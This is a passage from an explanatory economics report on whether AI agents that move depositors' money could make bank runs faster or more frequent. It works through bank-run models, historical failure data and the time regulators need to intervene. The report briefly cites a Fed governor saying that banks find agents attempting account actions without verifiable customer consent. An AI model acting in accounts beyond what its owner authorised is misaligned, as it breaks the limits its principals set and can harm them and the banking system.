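# AI agents, fast bank runs and the time left for humans to intervene

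## Runs, AI agents and the time left to intervene

In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at once, partly because each expects the others to. Central banks, deposit insurers and supervisors have usually had hours or days to stop a run by lending to the bank, guaranteeing its deposits or closing it in an orderly way. AI agents, programs that can act for their owners, for example by transferring money, could leave these institutions much less time.

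On 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents may speed up the outflow of deposits in periods of stress. He gave the warning in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech to a conference in Milan on AI in finance. Customers once had to make each transfer themselves. An agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign that the bank was in trouble, and move the money on its own. Charles, in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (2026), quotes Barr's warning of "runs that unfold in minutes, overwhelming traditional liquidity management and regulatory intervention timelines".

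Barr hedged his warning with "may", "could" and "potentially". Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives, had been starker at a hearing in June. He told bank regulators that with agents the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 could have taken seconds instead of hours, Banking Dive reported. "Minutes" and "seconds" are both conjectures, since neither speaker had an agent-driven run to measure. The idea is also fairly new to official lists of risks. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest Financial Stability Report cited AI as a salient risk, but the fears Reuters listed were cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and a slowdown in AI earnings that pulls down share prices. Barr added other dangers, including runs driven by agents.

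### How a bank with good loans can fail

Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard explain in *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) that a typical bank funds itself mainly with deposits, keeps a fraction of them to meet withdrawals and earns its income by lending out the rest. Since borrowers repay over years but depositors can ask for their money on any day, this works as long as depositors do not all withdraw their money at once.

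Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, and owes its depositors $92 million. The remaining $8 million is equity, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses first. The bank is solvent because its assets are worth more than its debts. If its borrowers were going to repay only $80 million, it would be insolvent, because that money and its cash would total $90 million, too little to cover its deposits however long everyone waited. Even a solvent bank can be illiquid, meaning that it cannot turn its assets into cash fast enough to pay what depositors want today.

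Suppose depositors at the solvent version of the bank ask for $50 million. The bank pays out its $10 million of cash and must raise the other $40 million by selling loans. A buyer with weeks to study those loans might pay 95 cents on the dollar, while one who has to decide tonight might pay 80. At 80 cents, the bank has to sell $50 million of loans to raise $40 million, which leaves it with $40 million of loans against $42 million of deposits. It is now insolvent, although no borrower has missed a payment. At 95 cents, the same bank could sell all its loans, repay every depositor and have $3.5 million left.

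The speed of withdrawals can decide whether the bank survives, even when the loans and the depositors are the same. Krogstrup and colleagues point out that a bank that loses deposits slowly can look for other funding or sell assets, while fast withdrawals can bring it down before it finds the money. A central bank can fill this gap by acting as a lender of last resort, which means lending against collateral to a bank that has lost other funding. If it lends the invented bank $40 million against its loans, the bank does not need to sell them cheaply. The same loan would not rescue the version whose borrowers will repay only $80 million, so officials want to know which kind of bank they are dealing with before they lend, and finding out takes time.

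Deposit insurance narrows the group of people with a reason to run. It guarantees each depositor's balance at a bank up to a limit, which in the United States was $250,000 in March 2023. Someone with savings under the limit gets them back even if the bank fails. Balances above the limit are uninsured deposits, and many belong to companies that keep their payroll and working cash in one place. Uninsured depositors can lose money if the bank fails, so they have good reason to watch what other depositors are doing.

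That makes their decision a coordination game, in which each party's best action depends on how many others take the same action. Suppose an uninsured depositor has one dollar in the invented bank on a night when buyers pay 80 cents for loans. If few others withdraw, the dollar is safe, and withdrawing it brings only the trouble of moving it. If everyone else withdraws, the bank can raise at most $82 million, and a depositor who waits until last gets nothing. Joining the crowd, with a random place in the queue, would have recovered about 89 cents on average. The run threshold, the point at which withdrawing becomes the better choice, is $42 million of withdrawals, a little under half of all deposits. By then the hurried loan sales have used up the bank's equity, and it can no longer repay in full everyone who stayed. If buyers pay 95 cents, there is no threshold, because the bank can repay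 everyone.

Researchers writing for the ECB, the euro area's central bank, note that investors may pull out because they are worried about economic fundamentals, because of what other investors do, or both. Fundamentals here means the value of a bank's assets and earnings, apart from what depositors do. An uninsured depositor who leaves the bank with $80 million of good loans is acting on fundamentals, and would be right to leave even if nobody else did. One who leaves the bank with $90 million of good loans is right only if enough others leave too. If they do, the result is a self-fulfilling panic, a run that causes the failure its participants feared at a bank that would otherwise have survived. The next section covers economists' formal models of how such panics start.

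### What an agent can do, and who watches it

In a November 2025 speech published by the Federal Reserve, Barr described AI as "algorithms that mimic human thought, communication, and choices". An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can also act on those choices for a person or a firm. A chatbot that explains which savings account pays more becomes an agent when the customer gives it a login and permission to move the money. A standing order also moves money, but it follows one fixed instruction, whereas an agent can read the news, weigh it against a loosely worded goal and decide when to move the money.

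Some products already let AI agents trade and make payments. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* cites Robinhood, a brokerage that has launched agentic trading and an agentic credit card, and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets approved agents make card transactions. In 2024, Krogstrup and colleagues described the kind of tool that matters for runs. Their hypothetical tool would automatically and instantly spread a customer's deposits across banks according to criteria such as interest, perceived safety or diversification. They thought identity checks might not stop it from opening new accounts once the customer had uploaded documents and given it a mandate.

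People can supervise such a system in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. For example, the agent prepares a transfer, then waits until its owner taps a button. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An owner who gets a notification after each transfer, and can switch the agent off, is on the loop. Switching the agent off prevents further transfers, but the owner generally cannot recall one already sent by instant payment.

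Both arrangements also exist on the official side. Humans are in the loop when a central bank's committee approves every emergency loan. They are on the loop when an exchange automatically halts trading after prices fall by a set amount, and staff can lift the halt.

### The window and the response

Whether anyone can stop a run depends on two lengths of time. The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of the run and the point after which the bank cannot be saved. The response time is what authorities or managers need to detect the run, decide what to do, obtain the authority to do it and carry it out. If those steps follow one another, intervention works only when

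$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{authority}} + T_{\text{execute}} < W,$$

where $W$ is the window and both clocks start at the first detectable sign. The measure must of course be a suitable one as well. A loan that arrives in time at an insolvent bank still does not make it solvent.

Each step has its own causes of delay.

- **Detection** means more than noticing that money is leaving. Someone has to work out why. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* points out that faster payment systems, under stress, leave less time to tell legitimate withdrawals from fraud or from an automated overreaction. Agents add to the difficulty. Barr said that major banks already find them attempting actions in retail accounts when the bank cannot verify that the customer agreed.
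- **Decision** includes the judgement between illiquid and insolvent, and the choice among lending, guaranteeing, pausing withdrawals and closing the bank.
- **Legal authority** can be the slowest part when a measure needs a vote or a second agency's consent.
- **Execution** covers the practical work: valuing the collateral, moving it to the central bank, sending the cash, telling depositors.

The invented bank fails once withdrawals reach $42 million, if it has to sell assets at hurried prices. If depositors withdraw $2 million an hour from the first sign of trouble, officials have 21 hours to intervene. At $2 million a minute, they have 21 minutes. (Real runs tend to speed up, so a steady rate is a simplification.) Suppose officials need one hour to detect the run, three to decide, one to get authority and three to execute. Those eight hours fit easily within the 21-hour window but far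 exceed the 21-minute one. Software that detected the run instantly would cut the total to seven hours, which is still far too long for the shorter window. Overlapping the steps helps somewhat, as when lawyers draft while supervisors are still checking the books, but the response still takes at least as long as its longest step. When the window is only minutes long, officials therefore have to shorten every step or finish some of them before the run begins.

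The other way to pass the test is to lengthen the window, but this too helps less when the run is faster. If the bank holds $30 million of cash and $70 million of loans, instead of $10 million and $90 million, it can withstand $62 million of withdrawals. The extra cash adds ten hours if depositors withdraw $2 million an hour, but only ten minutes if they withdraw $2 million a minute.

A policy of keeping "a human in the loop" could help or hurt, depending on whether it applies to depositors or officials. Requiring depositors to confirm each transfer slows withdrawals and lengthens the window for intervention, while requiring officials to confirm each step lengthens the response time on the other side of the inequality.

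Nobody can know during a run how long the window will last, either. It depends on how quickly the remaining depositors will move and what hurried buyers will pay, and officials learn both only as events unfold. Barr also mentions two kinds of responders. The bank's own treasurer, who manages its cash, may be quicker than any regulator but still too slow.

### Faster runs, or more of them

Barr's warning combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that agents would make a run faster once it had begun, and the second is that they would make runs more likely to begin. Barr's main wording concerns the first, since it takes the period of stress as given. The second arises from the description of agents acting on "stability signals", because an agent that reacts to a faint signal might start an outflow that its owner, acting alone, would never have joined.

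AI agents could do damage by making bank runs either more frequent or faster. Suppose a banking system has one serious run every ten years and its authorities stop four out of five. It then loses a bank to a run about once in 50 years. If agents double the number of runs and the authorities still stop four out of five, it loses a bank about once in 25 years. If the number of runs stays the same but they become so fast that the authorities stop only one in five, it loses a bank about once in 12.5 years. These rates are made up, but they show why evidence that agents seldom start runs would not settle whether the authorities need to respond faster.

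Opinions differ on how likely agent-driven runs are. Krogstrup and colleagues stressed how uncertain the effects of new technology are, but found it possible to imagine a significant rise in the frequency of runs. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia stand in the way of an agent such as Meta's Muse emptying consumers' bank accounts any time soon. US banks were also limiting AI agents by late October 2026, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). These obstacles are decent evidence that such runs are unlikely in the next year or so, but weaker evidence about later years, because banks can change their access rules and agents would remove the inertia. Banks also already find agents in customers' accounts, which suggests that the limits do not keep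 all of them out.

Much depends on whether agents would act alike. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported Barr's warning that traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways. This is called correlated action, in which many agents do the same thing at once because they share models, data or instructions, without communicating with each other. Barr was speaking of trading, and said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Depositors' agents might behave in the same way. But they might also read a bank's accounts better than a frightened customer does and leave the money where it is, which would make panics at sound banks rarer.

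Some of what people now call an agentic bank run is not a run. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* considers assistants that would move household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5.0%. The higher rate would give customers a reason to move their money even if they trusted their bank and ignored what other customers might do. Deposit insurance would give them no reason to stay, since their money can be just as well insured at another bank. Such an outflow could still cost a bank much of its cheap funding and so weaken its fundamentals. In its first minutes, it might also look exactly like a panic to a supervisor.

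## How a run becomes self-fulfilling

At the hypothetical bank with $90 million of good loans, each depositor's best choice depended on what the others did. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard account of how a sound bank gets into that position. It also explains why anyone would accept such a fragile arrangement.

### Why a bank promises more than it can pay at once

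People in the model invest money without knowing when they will need it. The investment pays well after two periods, but anyone who ends it after one gets back only the original sum. Partway through, each person learns whether they need the money now or can wait. Nobody else can check whether they need it, so an insurer could not sell them a policy against needing the money early.

A bank can provide the missing insurance. Suppose 100 people deposit 1 each, the investment pays 1.5 if held to the end, and 25 of them will need their money early. The bank promises 1.1 to anyone who withdraws early. It pays 27.5 to those 25 people and leaves 72.5 invested, which grows to 108.75, or 1.45 for each of the 75 who waited. Compared with investing alone, those who wait give up 0.05 and those who cannot wait gain 0.10. People who dislike risk will take this deal before they know which group they will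 be in. The bank does not have to work out who needs the money early, since anyone able to wait would rather have 1.45 than 1.1.

Every depositor can claim the promised 1.1. If all 100 do so at once, the bank owes 110 but has only 100. It pays people in the order they arrive, so about 90 get their money in full and those at the back get almost nothing. A bank that promised only 1 could always pay everybody, but its early withdrawers would be no better off than if they had invested alone. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that a deposit contract immune to runs provides no liquidity service.

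### A worked example

In that model, a bank that ends an investment early loses only the growth, whereas a real bank that sells loans in a hurry takes a loss. Diamond and Dybvig note that such selling costs would not change their analysis.

Suppose that 100 depositors have each deposited 1 in a bank that they own jointly. The bank has 20 in cash and 80 in loans. Each unit of loans pays 1.3 if the bank holds it and 0.7 if the bank sells it early. Depositors who leave early are owed 1 each, and those who stay share what is left at the end.

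The first 20 withdrawals come out of cash and do no harm. The 80 depositors who stay share the full 104 from the loans, or 1.30 each. After that, the bank has to sell about 1.43 of loans to pay each leaver, and those loans would have brought in 1.86. Every further withdrawal of 1 therefore costs the remaining depositors 1.86. If $n$ depositors leave, with $n$ between 20 and 76, each one who stays gets

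$$\frac{1.3\left(80-\frac{n-20}{0.7}\right)}{100-n}.$$

| Depositors who leave early | Loans sold | Each remaining depositor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 34 | 20 | 1.18 |
| 48 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 62 | 60 | 0.68 |
| 76 | 80 | 0 |

Staying pays more than withdrawing as long as fewer than 48 people have withdrawn. After 48 withdrawals, the bank still has 40 of loans, which will pay 52, or 1 each to the 52 people who remain. Past this run threshold, anyone who expects the withdrawals to continue does better to withdraw too. The bank can pay only 76 people early, because it has 20 in cash and can get only 56 for all its loans.

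This bank has two equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep to theirs. If only the 20 people who need cash leave, a depositor who can wait does better by staying, which gets them 1.30 instead of 1. If everyone tries to leave, a depositor does better by leaving too, because that gives them a 76% chance of getting 1, while anyone who stays gets nothing. The loans and the borrowers are identical in both cases, so whichever outcome depositors expect is the one they bring about.

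Even a small shortfall can make a run self-fulfilling. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) applies the model to Silicon Valley Bank, with $173.1 billion of deposits, $13 billion of liquid assets and $174 billion of illiquid ones. Assuming a hurried sale brings 85 cents on the dollar, the bank could pay only 93 cents per dollar deposited if everyone ran. That seven-cent shortfall is enough to make both a run and the absence of one equilibria.

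In Diamond and Dybvig's model, depositors move from one equilibrium to the other when their expectations change, which "could depend on almost anything". People will still use the bank if they think a run is possible but unlikely. But the model doesn't show how likely a run is, so a supervisor can't use it to decide which banks to worry about.

### How slightly different information gives one answer

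Part of the answer depends on how good the loans are. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, a review of the evidence by two Federal Reserve economists and one at MIT, use a simple version of the theory to mark out which banks a panic can destroy. Let $D$ be deposits, $C$ cash and $L$ loans. Let $\theta$ be what each dollar of loans will pay if the bank keeps them, and $\rho$ the share of that value lost if the bank fails and someone else takes them over. Two values of $\theta$ matter:

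$$\theta_{\text{solvency}}=\frac{D-C}{L},\qquad \theta_{\text{liquidity}}=\frac{D-C}{(1-\rho)L}.$$

Below the solvency value, the bank cannot repay everyone even if they all wait, so depositors run whatever they expect each other to do. Above the liquidity value, it can repay everyone even after a failure, so depositors have no reason to panic. Between the two values, a run is possible but not inevitable.

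For the bank with $92 million of deposits, $10 million of cash and $90 million of good loans, the two values are 0.91 and 1.14 if failure costs 20% of the loans' value. Its loans pay 1.00, which is between the two, so a panic could destroy it. If failure costs only 5%, the liquidity value drops to 0.96 and the bank is safe. In the version where borrowers will repay only $80 million, the loans pay 0.89, which is too low for the bank to survive in either case.

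That still leaves two possible outcomes in the middle range. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin helped develop global games, a method for determining which one occurs, and Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) applied it to banks in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*. In their model, each depositor gets a slightly inaccurate private estimate of how good the bank's assets are. This replaces the assumption that all depositors know the quality exactly and know that everyone else knows it too.

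When the errors are small, this change produces a single cutoff. Depositors withdraw if their estimate of the bank's health is below it and stay if it is above. A depositor with a very low estimate withdraws whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly higher estimate realises that many others have probably seen very low ones, and withdraws too. That gives depositors with slightly higher estimates still a reason to leave, and the reasoning continues upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from depositors whose estimates are so high that they would stay whatever happened, and the two chains meet at the cutoff. The downward chain can start only if some banks are so healthy that staying is always right.

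A simplified version gives a formula for the cutoff. Suppose that, compared with withdrawing, a depositor who stays gains $g$ if the bank survives and loses $l$ if it fails, and that the bank survives as long as the share of depositors who withdraw is no more than $k$. A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff needs to know how many others have lower estimates, because all of them will withdraw.

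If the depositors stood in line from the lowest estimate to the highest, where would this one be? The depositor knows one number, their own estimate, and cannot tell whether its error made it too high or too low. Without strong prior beliefs about the bank, every place in the line is equally likely. The share of depositors who withdraw is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the bank survives with probability $k$. Staying is worthwhile if

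$$kg-(1-k)l>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad k>\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

Depositors run on a bank if the share of deposits it can pay out without failing is below $l/(g+l)$. With $g=0.05$ and $l=0.20$, the cutoff is 0.20 divided by 0.25, or 80%, so even a bank that could pay out 70% of its deposits would suffer a run. The cutoff is this high because these depositors lose four times as much if the bank fails as they gain if it survives, so they want survival to be at least four times as likely as failure.

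The gain $g$ includes the interest and convenience of the account, as well as the trouble a depositor avoids by not moving the money. If moving it became so easy that $g$ fell to 0.01, the cutoff would rise to about 95%. Full deposit insurance brings both $l$ and the cutoff close to zero.

The bank in the worked example fails a similar test. If all 100 depositors are free to wait, and one of them thinks every possible number of withdrawals is equally likely, that depositor expects to get about 0.76 by staying and 0.97 by withdrawing. With the early sale price fixed at 0.7, the loans would have to pay about 1.67 to make staying the better choice, even though the bank is solvent if they pay at least 1.

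The single equilibrium depends on depositors having different information. If they all trust the same precise figure, none of them has to wonder how their own estimate compares with everyone else's, and a run and no run are both possible equilibria again. Depositors' AI agents that share a model and data might be closer to that case than people who each form their own view, which would make the agents' behaviour harder to predict from fundamentals.

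### Panic or losses

Whether panics often destroy solvent banks is a separate question from whether they can, and the best historical evidence suggests that they seldom have.

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the accounts of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, of which 5,120 failed. The failing banks had usually been deteriorating for years. Bad loans mounted, profits shrank and the banks came to depend on expensive borrowing, often after rapid growth. Given one bank that would fail within a year and one that would not, a simple statistical model based on these signs rated the first as riskier 86% of the time before federal deposit insurance, and 95% of the time from 1959.

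Runs were common in 1880–1934, when deposits fell by 14% on average between a failing bank's last published accounts and its failure, compared with 2.5% in 1993–2024. But the failures that followed heavy withdrawals were as predictable from the banks' accounts as other failures. If panics had struck healthy banks at random, those failures should have been much harder to predict.

Predictability alone cannot distinguish an insolvent bank from a weak one that could have survived, so Correia and colleagues examined how much was recovered from banks' assets after they failed. Before deposit insurance, the officials who wound up failed national banks collected an average of 52% of the assets' stated value. If a bank owed 85 cents for every dollar of assets on its books, and those assets eventually brought in 52 cents, it could have been solvent on the day it closed only if the closure itself destroyed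 about 39% of the assets' value. Such a large loss seems unlikely, because the officials often held loans for years to avoid selling them cheaply.

Correia and colleagues did this calculation bank by bank and estimated that runs on solvent banks could have caused under 8% of failures if closure destroyed no value, and 22% if it destroyed about a fifth. Examiners at the time blamed runs for fewer than 2% of the failures they classified.

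In a conference discussion of the paper *Failing Banks*, Baron (2025) called runs the "final convulsions" of banks whose assets had already gone bad. In earlier work, Baron, Verner and a third economist found that bank shares crashed about nine months before panics began. Baron also pointed out that one would most expect sound banks to fail for lack of cash in the period before the Federal Reserve, when there were thousands of tiny, undiversified banks and few official rescues.

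Even the Bank of the United States, the most famous supposed victim of panic, now looks like a doubtful example. Milton Friedman called the bank, which failed in December 1930, a "perfectly good bank", but later historians found that it had lent heavily on real estate that was losing value, lent to insiders and used fraud to hide its condition. Examiners had known of the problems well before it closed.

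A study of failed banks misses the runs that banks survived. To include them, *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used language models to search old newspapers and identified 3,984 runs between 1863 and 1934. More than half (2,074) did not end in failure. Among national banks, a run raised the chance of failure within the year by 59 percentage points for the weakest tenth and by about 10 points for the strongest tenth.

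Their most telling cases are 53 runs that newspapers traced to a mistake. Depositors ran on the First National Bank of Minneapolis after papers confused it with a bank in Memphis that had stopped paying. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered to watch a famous boxer make a deposit, and passers-by mistook it for a run and started one. These runs are about as close as history comes to Diamond and Dybvig's panic without a cause. On average they raised the chance of failure by only 11 percentage points, and they had no measurable effect on the strongest third of banks. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few runs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a false alarm can bring down any bank.

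This evidence is easier to reconcile with Goldstein and Pauzner's theory. In their model, panics strike banks whose fundamentals have fallen below the cutoff, so weak accounts should predict runs. Correia and colleagues accept that predictability does not rule out runs that close weak banks which would otherwise have remained solvent. Their main evidence against this explanation is the low recovery rate. But when many banks in a region close at the same time, local businesses lose credit and fail, which makes every other bank's loans worth less. Some of the losses found at a failed bank may therefore be damage from runs elsewhere. The statistical forecasts in *Failing Banks* are consistent with this, since more banks failed from 1930 to 1933 than their earlier accounts would have suggested.

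Losses and panic can also reinforce each other. A bank with bad loans loses some depositors and replaces their money with more expensive funding, which cuts its profits and alarms more depositors. But many insolvent banks stay open for a long time because depositors are not paying attention. A year before failing, nearly half of the banks that failed before deposit insurance had a predicted risk of failure above 20% over three years, compared with an average of 2.5%. According to Correia and colleagues, many of these failures needed a double trigger, insolvency followed by a run.

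Silicon Valley Bank shows how hard it can be to separate the two. In the Diamond-Dybvig calculation above, the bank could have carried on if its depositors had stayed. In a different model, from *The not-so-hidden risks of 'hidden-to-maturity' accounting* (2024), a run was possible but avoidable in the last three quarters of 2021, and from early 2022 the bank was certain to run out of cash. The actual run came about a year later. If the second model is right, depositors had reason to run well before they did, and panic explains when the bank failed better than why it failed.

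There is strong evidence that losses are the usual root cause, and fatal runs on clearly healthy banks look very rare. The number of weak but solvent banks that have failed because of panic is much less certain. The 8% to 22% range depends on assumptions about how much value a closure destroys, and it comes from an era with different banks and slower withdrawals.

### What stopping a run is worth

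The disagreement over what causes runs matters to officials trying to stop one. In the worked example, depositors receive 124 in total if only the 20 people who need cash withdraw, but 76 if everyone runs. Stopping that run saves depositors 48, and an emergency loan that the bank can repay is enough to stop it.

Suppose the loans will pay only 0.9 if held, while hurried buyers still offer 0.7. The bank is insolvent, since it will have 92 to meet deposits of 100. Stopping the run still saves 16, because holding the loans brings in more than selling them in a hurry, but somebody has to bear the remaining loss of 8. If officials lend the bank enough to pay everyone at the front of the queue in full, that loss falls on those who stayed, or on the lender. If the loans are worth only 0.7 however long the bank holds them, stopping the run saves nothing and only changes who bears the loss.

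There is some historical evidence for both points. In a short version of *Bank Failures* (2026), Correia and colleagues cite a comparison of two regional Federal Reserve banks during the Depression. The Atlanta Fed lent generously to troubled banks while the St. Louis Fed held back, and the evidence suggests that the lending reduced failures. They also cite research on targeted emergency lending in this century, which found that it never resolved a bank's distress unless someone also repaired the balance sheet, for instance by putting in new capital.

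The wider economic damage also depends on the bank's strength. In the newspaper study, lending and deposits in a city fell by more than 20% after a run on a weak bank but barely changed after a run on a strong one. Banks hit by runs that began with a mistake lost deposits for a while, but other local banks took them in, so stopping those runs would have helped the banks more than their cities.

Even strong banks may need help from officials in a fast run. The strong banks in the newspaper study survived through measures that took time. Owners put in their own money, other banks lent, wagons of cash arrived where the queue could see them, and some banks stopped paying out while examiners went through the books. Failures after a run built up over about 40 days. A run that took minutes would leave a sound bank little chance to do any of this, so the old survival rates are probably too optimistic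 for such a run.

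## What speed changes in a coordination game

The speed of a run makes no difference in the models of Diamond and Dybvig and of Goldstein and Pauzner. Depositors all choose at once, and the outcome depends on how many withdraw and how much the bank can pay. The 80% cutoff calculated above would be the same whether transfers took a second or a week. Speed can matter only if withdrawals take time to weaken the bank, depositors take time to learn about it, or officials take time to respond.

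### When depositors learn quickly

Koh, Li and Uzui (2025), in *Inertial Coordination Games*, let players choose again and again. Applied to a bank, their model has every depositor decide in each round whether to keep money there, with complete freedom to switch. The bank's condition depends on its fundamentals and on how many people stayed in the round before. This delay between what depositors do and its effect on the bank is the inertia of the title. Staying in round $t$ pays

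$$\theta_t=\theta+\lambda_{t-1},$$

where $\theta$ is the bank's underlying strength, which never changes, and $\lambda_{t-1}$ is the share of depositors who stayed in the previous round. Withdrawing pays a fixed amount $c$.

Suppose $c$ is 1 and the bank's strength is 0.6. Staying pays 1.6 if everyone else stayed and 0.6 if nobody did. The bank counts as strong because 0.6 is above the dividing line of 0.5, the strength at which a depositor who expects half of the others to stay is indifferent between staying and withdrawing.

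Depositors do not know the bank's strength. In every round, each gets a private, slightly inaccurate reading of it and combines that reading with earlier ones. They do not see how many others have withdrawn, but Koh and colleagues show that a rough private view of past withdrawals would have the same effect as a more accurate reading of the bank's strength.

Suppose a rumour drives out 80% of depositors before round 1. Staying in round 1 then pays the bank's strength plus 0.2, so only people who estimate the strength at 0.8 or more will stay. In round 2, everyone can work out that the others used this cutoff. If round 1 estimates were typically off by 0.05, someone who now puts the strength at 0.77 estimates that about 31% of the others were above the cutoff and stayed. Staying then pays about 1.08, which is more than withdrawing pays. The cutoff therefore falls to about 0.76 and keeps falling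 towards 0.5. Once it drops below 0.6, depositors start coming back.

The cutoff may stop falling before it gets that far. It can fall only while depositors just below it think that many others were above it. When everyone's estimates are very accurate, a depositor just below the cutoff knows that nearly everyone else was also below it and withdrew. That depositor then withdraws too, so the cutoff hardly moves.

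The result depends on how fast precision grows, where precision is one divided by the variance of a depositor's remaining error. If precision grows more slowly than the square of the number of rounds, the cutoff always reaches 0.5 and the bank's fundamentals alone determine the outcome. If it grows faster, the cutoff's steps shrink so quickly that the cutoff stops short of 0.5, and the initial shock permanently affects the outcome.

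In Koh and colleagues' example of slow learning, depositors receive one independent reading per round, so by round 11 their precision is 11 times what it was in round 1. In the fast example, depositors meet a random partner each round and pool everything they know. Their precision doubles every round and reaches 1,024 times its round 1 level by round 11.

With independent readings, the model's equations put the cutoff below 0.6 in round 17, and depositors return to the bank. With pooling, the cutoff settles at about 0.68. By then all the depositors know that the bank's strength is 0.6 and that they would be better off if they all stayed. They withdraw anyway because everyone else has, so better information does not end this self-fulfilling run on a strong bank.

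Fast learning can also save a weak bank. If the bank's strength is 0.4 and 80% of depositors stay at the start, slow learners eventually leave, while those who learn fast by pooling their information stay. Fast learning tends to preserve whatever most depositors did first. In this model, it endangers a strong bank only if the initial shock drives out more than half of the depositors, so a minor rumour would not be enough.

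Koh and colleagues see their result as reconciling the two views of bank failure, since failures follow fundamentals when depositors learn slowly, while fast learning allows panics. On that reading, panics seldom destroyed healthy banks in the past partly because depositors learned slowly. The historical record would then be a weaker guide to depositors whose agents share information every minute.

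The model leaves out bank failure. In the slow-learning example, fewer than 1% of depositors have money in the bank in round 10. A real bank would have closed long before its depositors returned in round 17, so slow learning protects a strong bank only if somebody keeps it open until depositors return.

It is also unclear which way AI agents would push the outcome, because they would probably speed up both learning and transfers, which have opposite effects in the model. The outcome depends on the speed of learning relative to the delay before withdrawals affect the bank. If that delay shrinks towards zero while learning per hour stays the same, the outcome moves back towards fundamentals.

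The model does give supervisors a reason to distrust a quiet start. At the weak bank, with independent readings and the same initial error of 0.05, fewer than 1% of depositors are out in round 10, 17% in round 14, 55% in round 17 and 87% in round 20. Withdrawals jump because depositors' estimates have become so similar that they reach the point of leaving almost together. With much noisier readings, the withdrawals would be gradual. Koh and colleagues point out that such a spike need not come from new public information or a sudden change of expectations. In this example, fundamentals had made it inevitable from the start.

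### Fear of the next creditor to leave

*Dynamic Debt Runs* (He and Xiong, 2009) shows how a run can start among lenders who have the same information but decide at different times. In the paper, a firm borrows from many small lenders whose loans fall due on different dates. Financial firms often arrange their debts this way to avoid refinancing too much on one day. Everyone can see the value of the firm's assets, which changes constantly.

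A lender whose loan falls due can take the money or renew. A lender who renews cannot leave until the new loan ends. During that time the firm's assets may lose value and other lenders may refuse to renew, which could force the firm to sell everything at a low price. Each lender therefore wants a safety margin, and wants a larger one if the others do.

In He and Xiong's main example, loans last 37 days on average and a hurried sale brings in 60% of what the assets are worth. If every lender refuses to renew, the firm's credit lines keep it going for 18 days on average. Lenders stop renewing when the assets are worth less than 1.59 times the debt.

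If a hurried sale would bring in only 40%, a lender who expected the others to carry on as before would raise the threshold from 1.59 to 1.63. But the others are making the same calculation, and each increase justifies a further one until the threshold reaches 2.38. The lenders' reactions to each other make the increase about 20 times as large.

Shorter loans have a similar effect. When the average loan shortens from five years to about a week, the threshold rises from 1.15 to 1.64. A shorter loan makes a lender more willing to renew because it can leave sooner, but also less willing because the other lenders can too. The second effect is stronger in most of the cases He and Xiong tried.

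As loans get closer to being repayable on demand, the threshold rises towards a limit, where a hurried sale would raise just enough to repay everybody. In the main example, this limit is about 1.67, only slightly above the threshold for weekly loans.

Bank depositors can already withdraw their money on demand, but an AI agent could consider doing so more often than a customer does. A customer who thinks about the bank once a month is a little like a lender with a one-month loan, while an agent that checks every minute is close to a lender who can demand repayment at any time. If the analogy holds, replacing daily checks with checks every minute would hardly change how weak a bank must be before its depositors run. It would mainly shorten the time the bank has once they start.

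In a later draft, He and Xiong (2010) compare these lenders with lenders who all decide once, at the same time. The simultaneous lenders have no reason to run if a hurried sale of the firm's assets would repay everyone. Lenders who decide at different times may still run if the assets' value is volatile enough (above about 30% a year in the main example), because a firm that could repay everyone today might not be able to next month. Spreading out the decisions protects the firm from losing all its funding at once, but it gives each lender a reason to leave before later lenders do.

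The published version, *Dynamic debt runs* (2012), also reports that attempts to buy time, such as temporarily keeping a firm alive during a run or lengthening its debts, can make runs worse when volatility is high enough. A likely reason is that the assets have more time to lose value while the remaining lenders wait.

As He and Xiong prove, each lender gains from a shorter loan if the others' loans stay the same, so no lender has a reason to slow down alone. In *The Maturity Rat Race*, Brunnermeier and Oehmke describe how a borrower shortens one creditor's contract at the expense of the others, who then choose shorter contracts too. The borrower may end up relying on extremely short-term debt. Depositors could likewise be tempted to choose faster AI agents, even if all of them would be safer with slower ones, because the agent that withdraws first protects its owner.

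### Faster, more simultaneous or more alike

Warnings about fast runs often combine three changes that can happen separately: each depositor acts faster, more depositors act at the same moment, and depositors rely on more similar information.

Suppose 1,000 customers each need ten minutes to move their money. If they decide to move it on different days, the bank may have a week to respond. If one news alert prompts them all, the bank has ten minutes, although no customer has become any quicker. If the customers instead use agents that can transfer money in a second but review their accounts at scattered times over a week, the bank again has about a week.

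Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model these changes with a global game like the one behind the 80% cutoff. They represent faster individual action as a better chance of getting out. People who try to run succeed with probability $p$, while AI agents always succeed. If a share $\mu$ of investors are agents, the cutoff becomes

$$k^*=\frac{l}{g+l}\,\bigl[(1-\mu)p+\mu\bigr],$$

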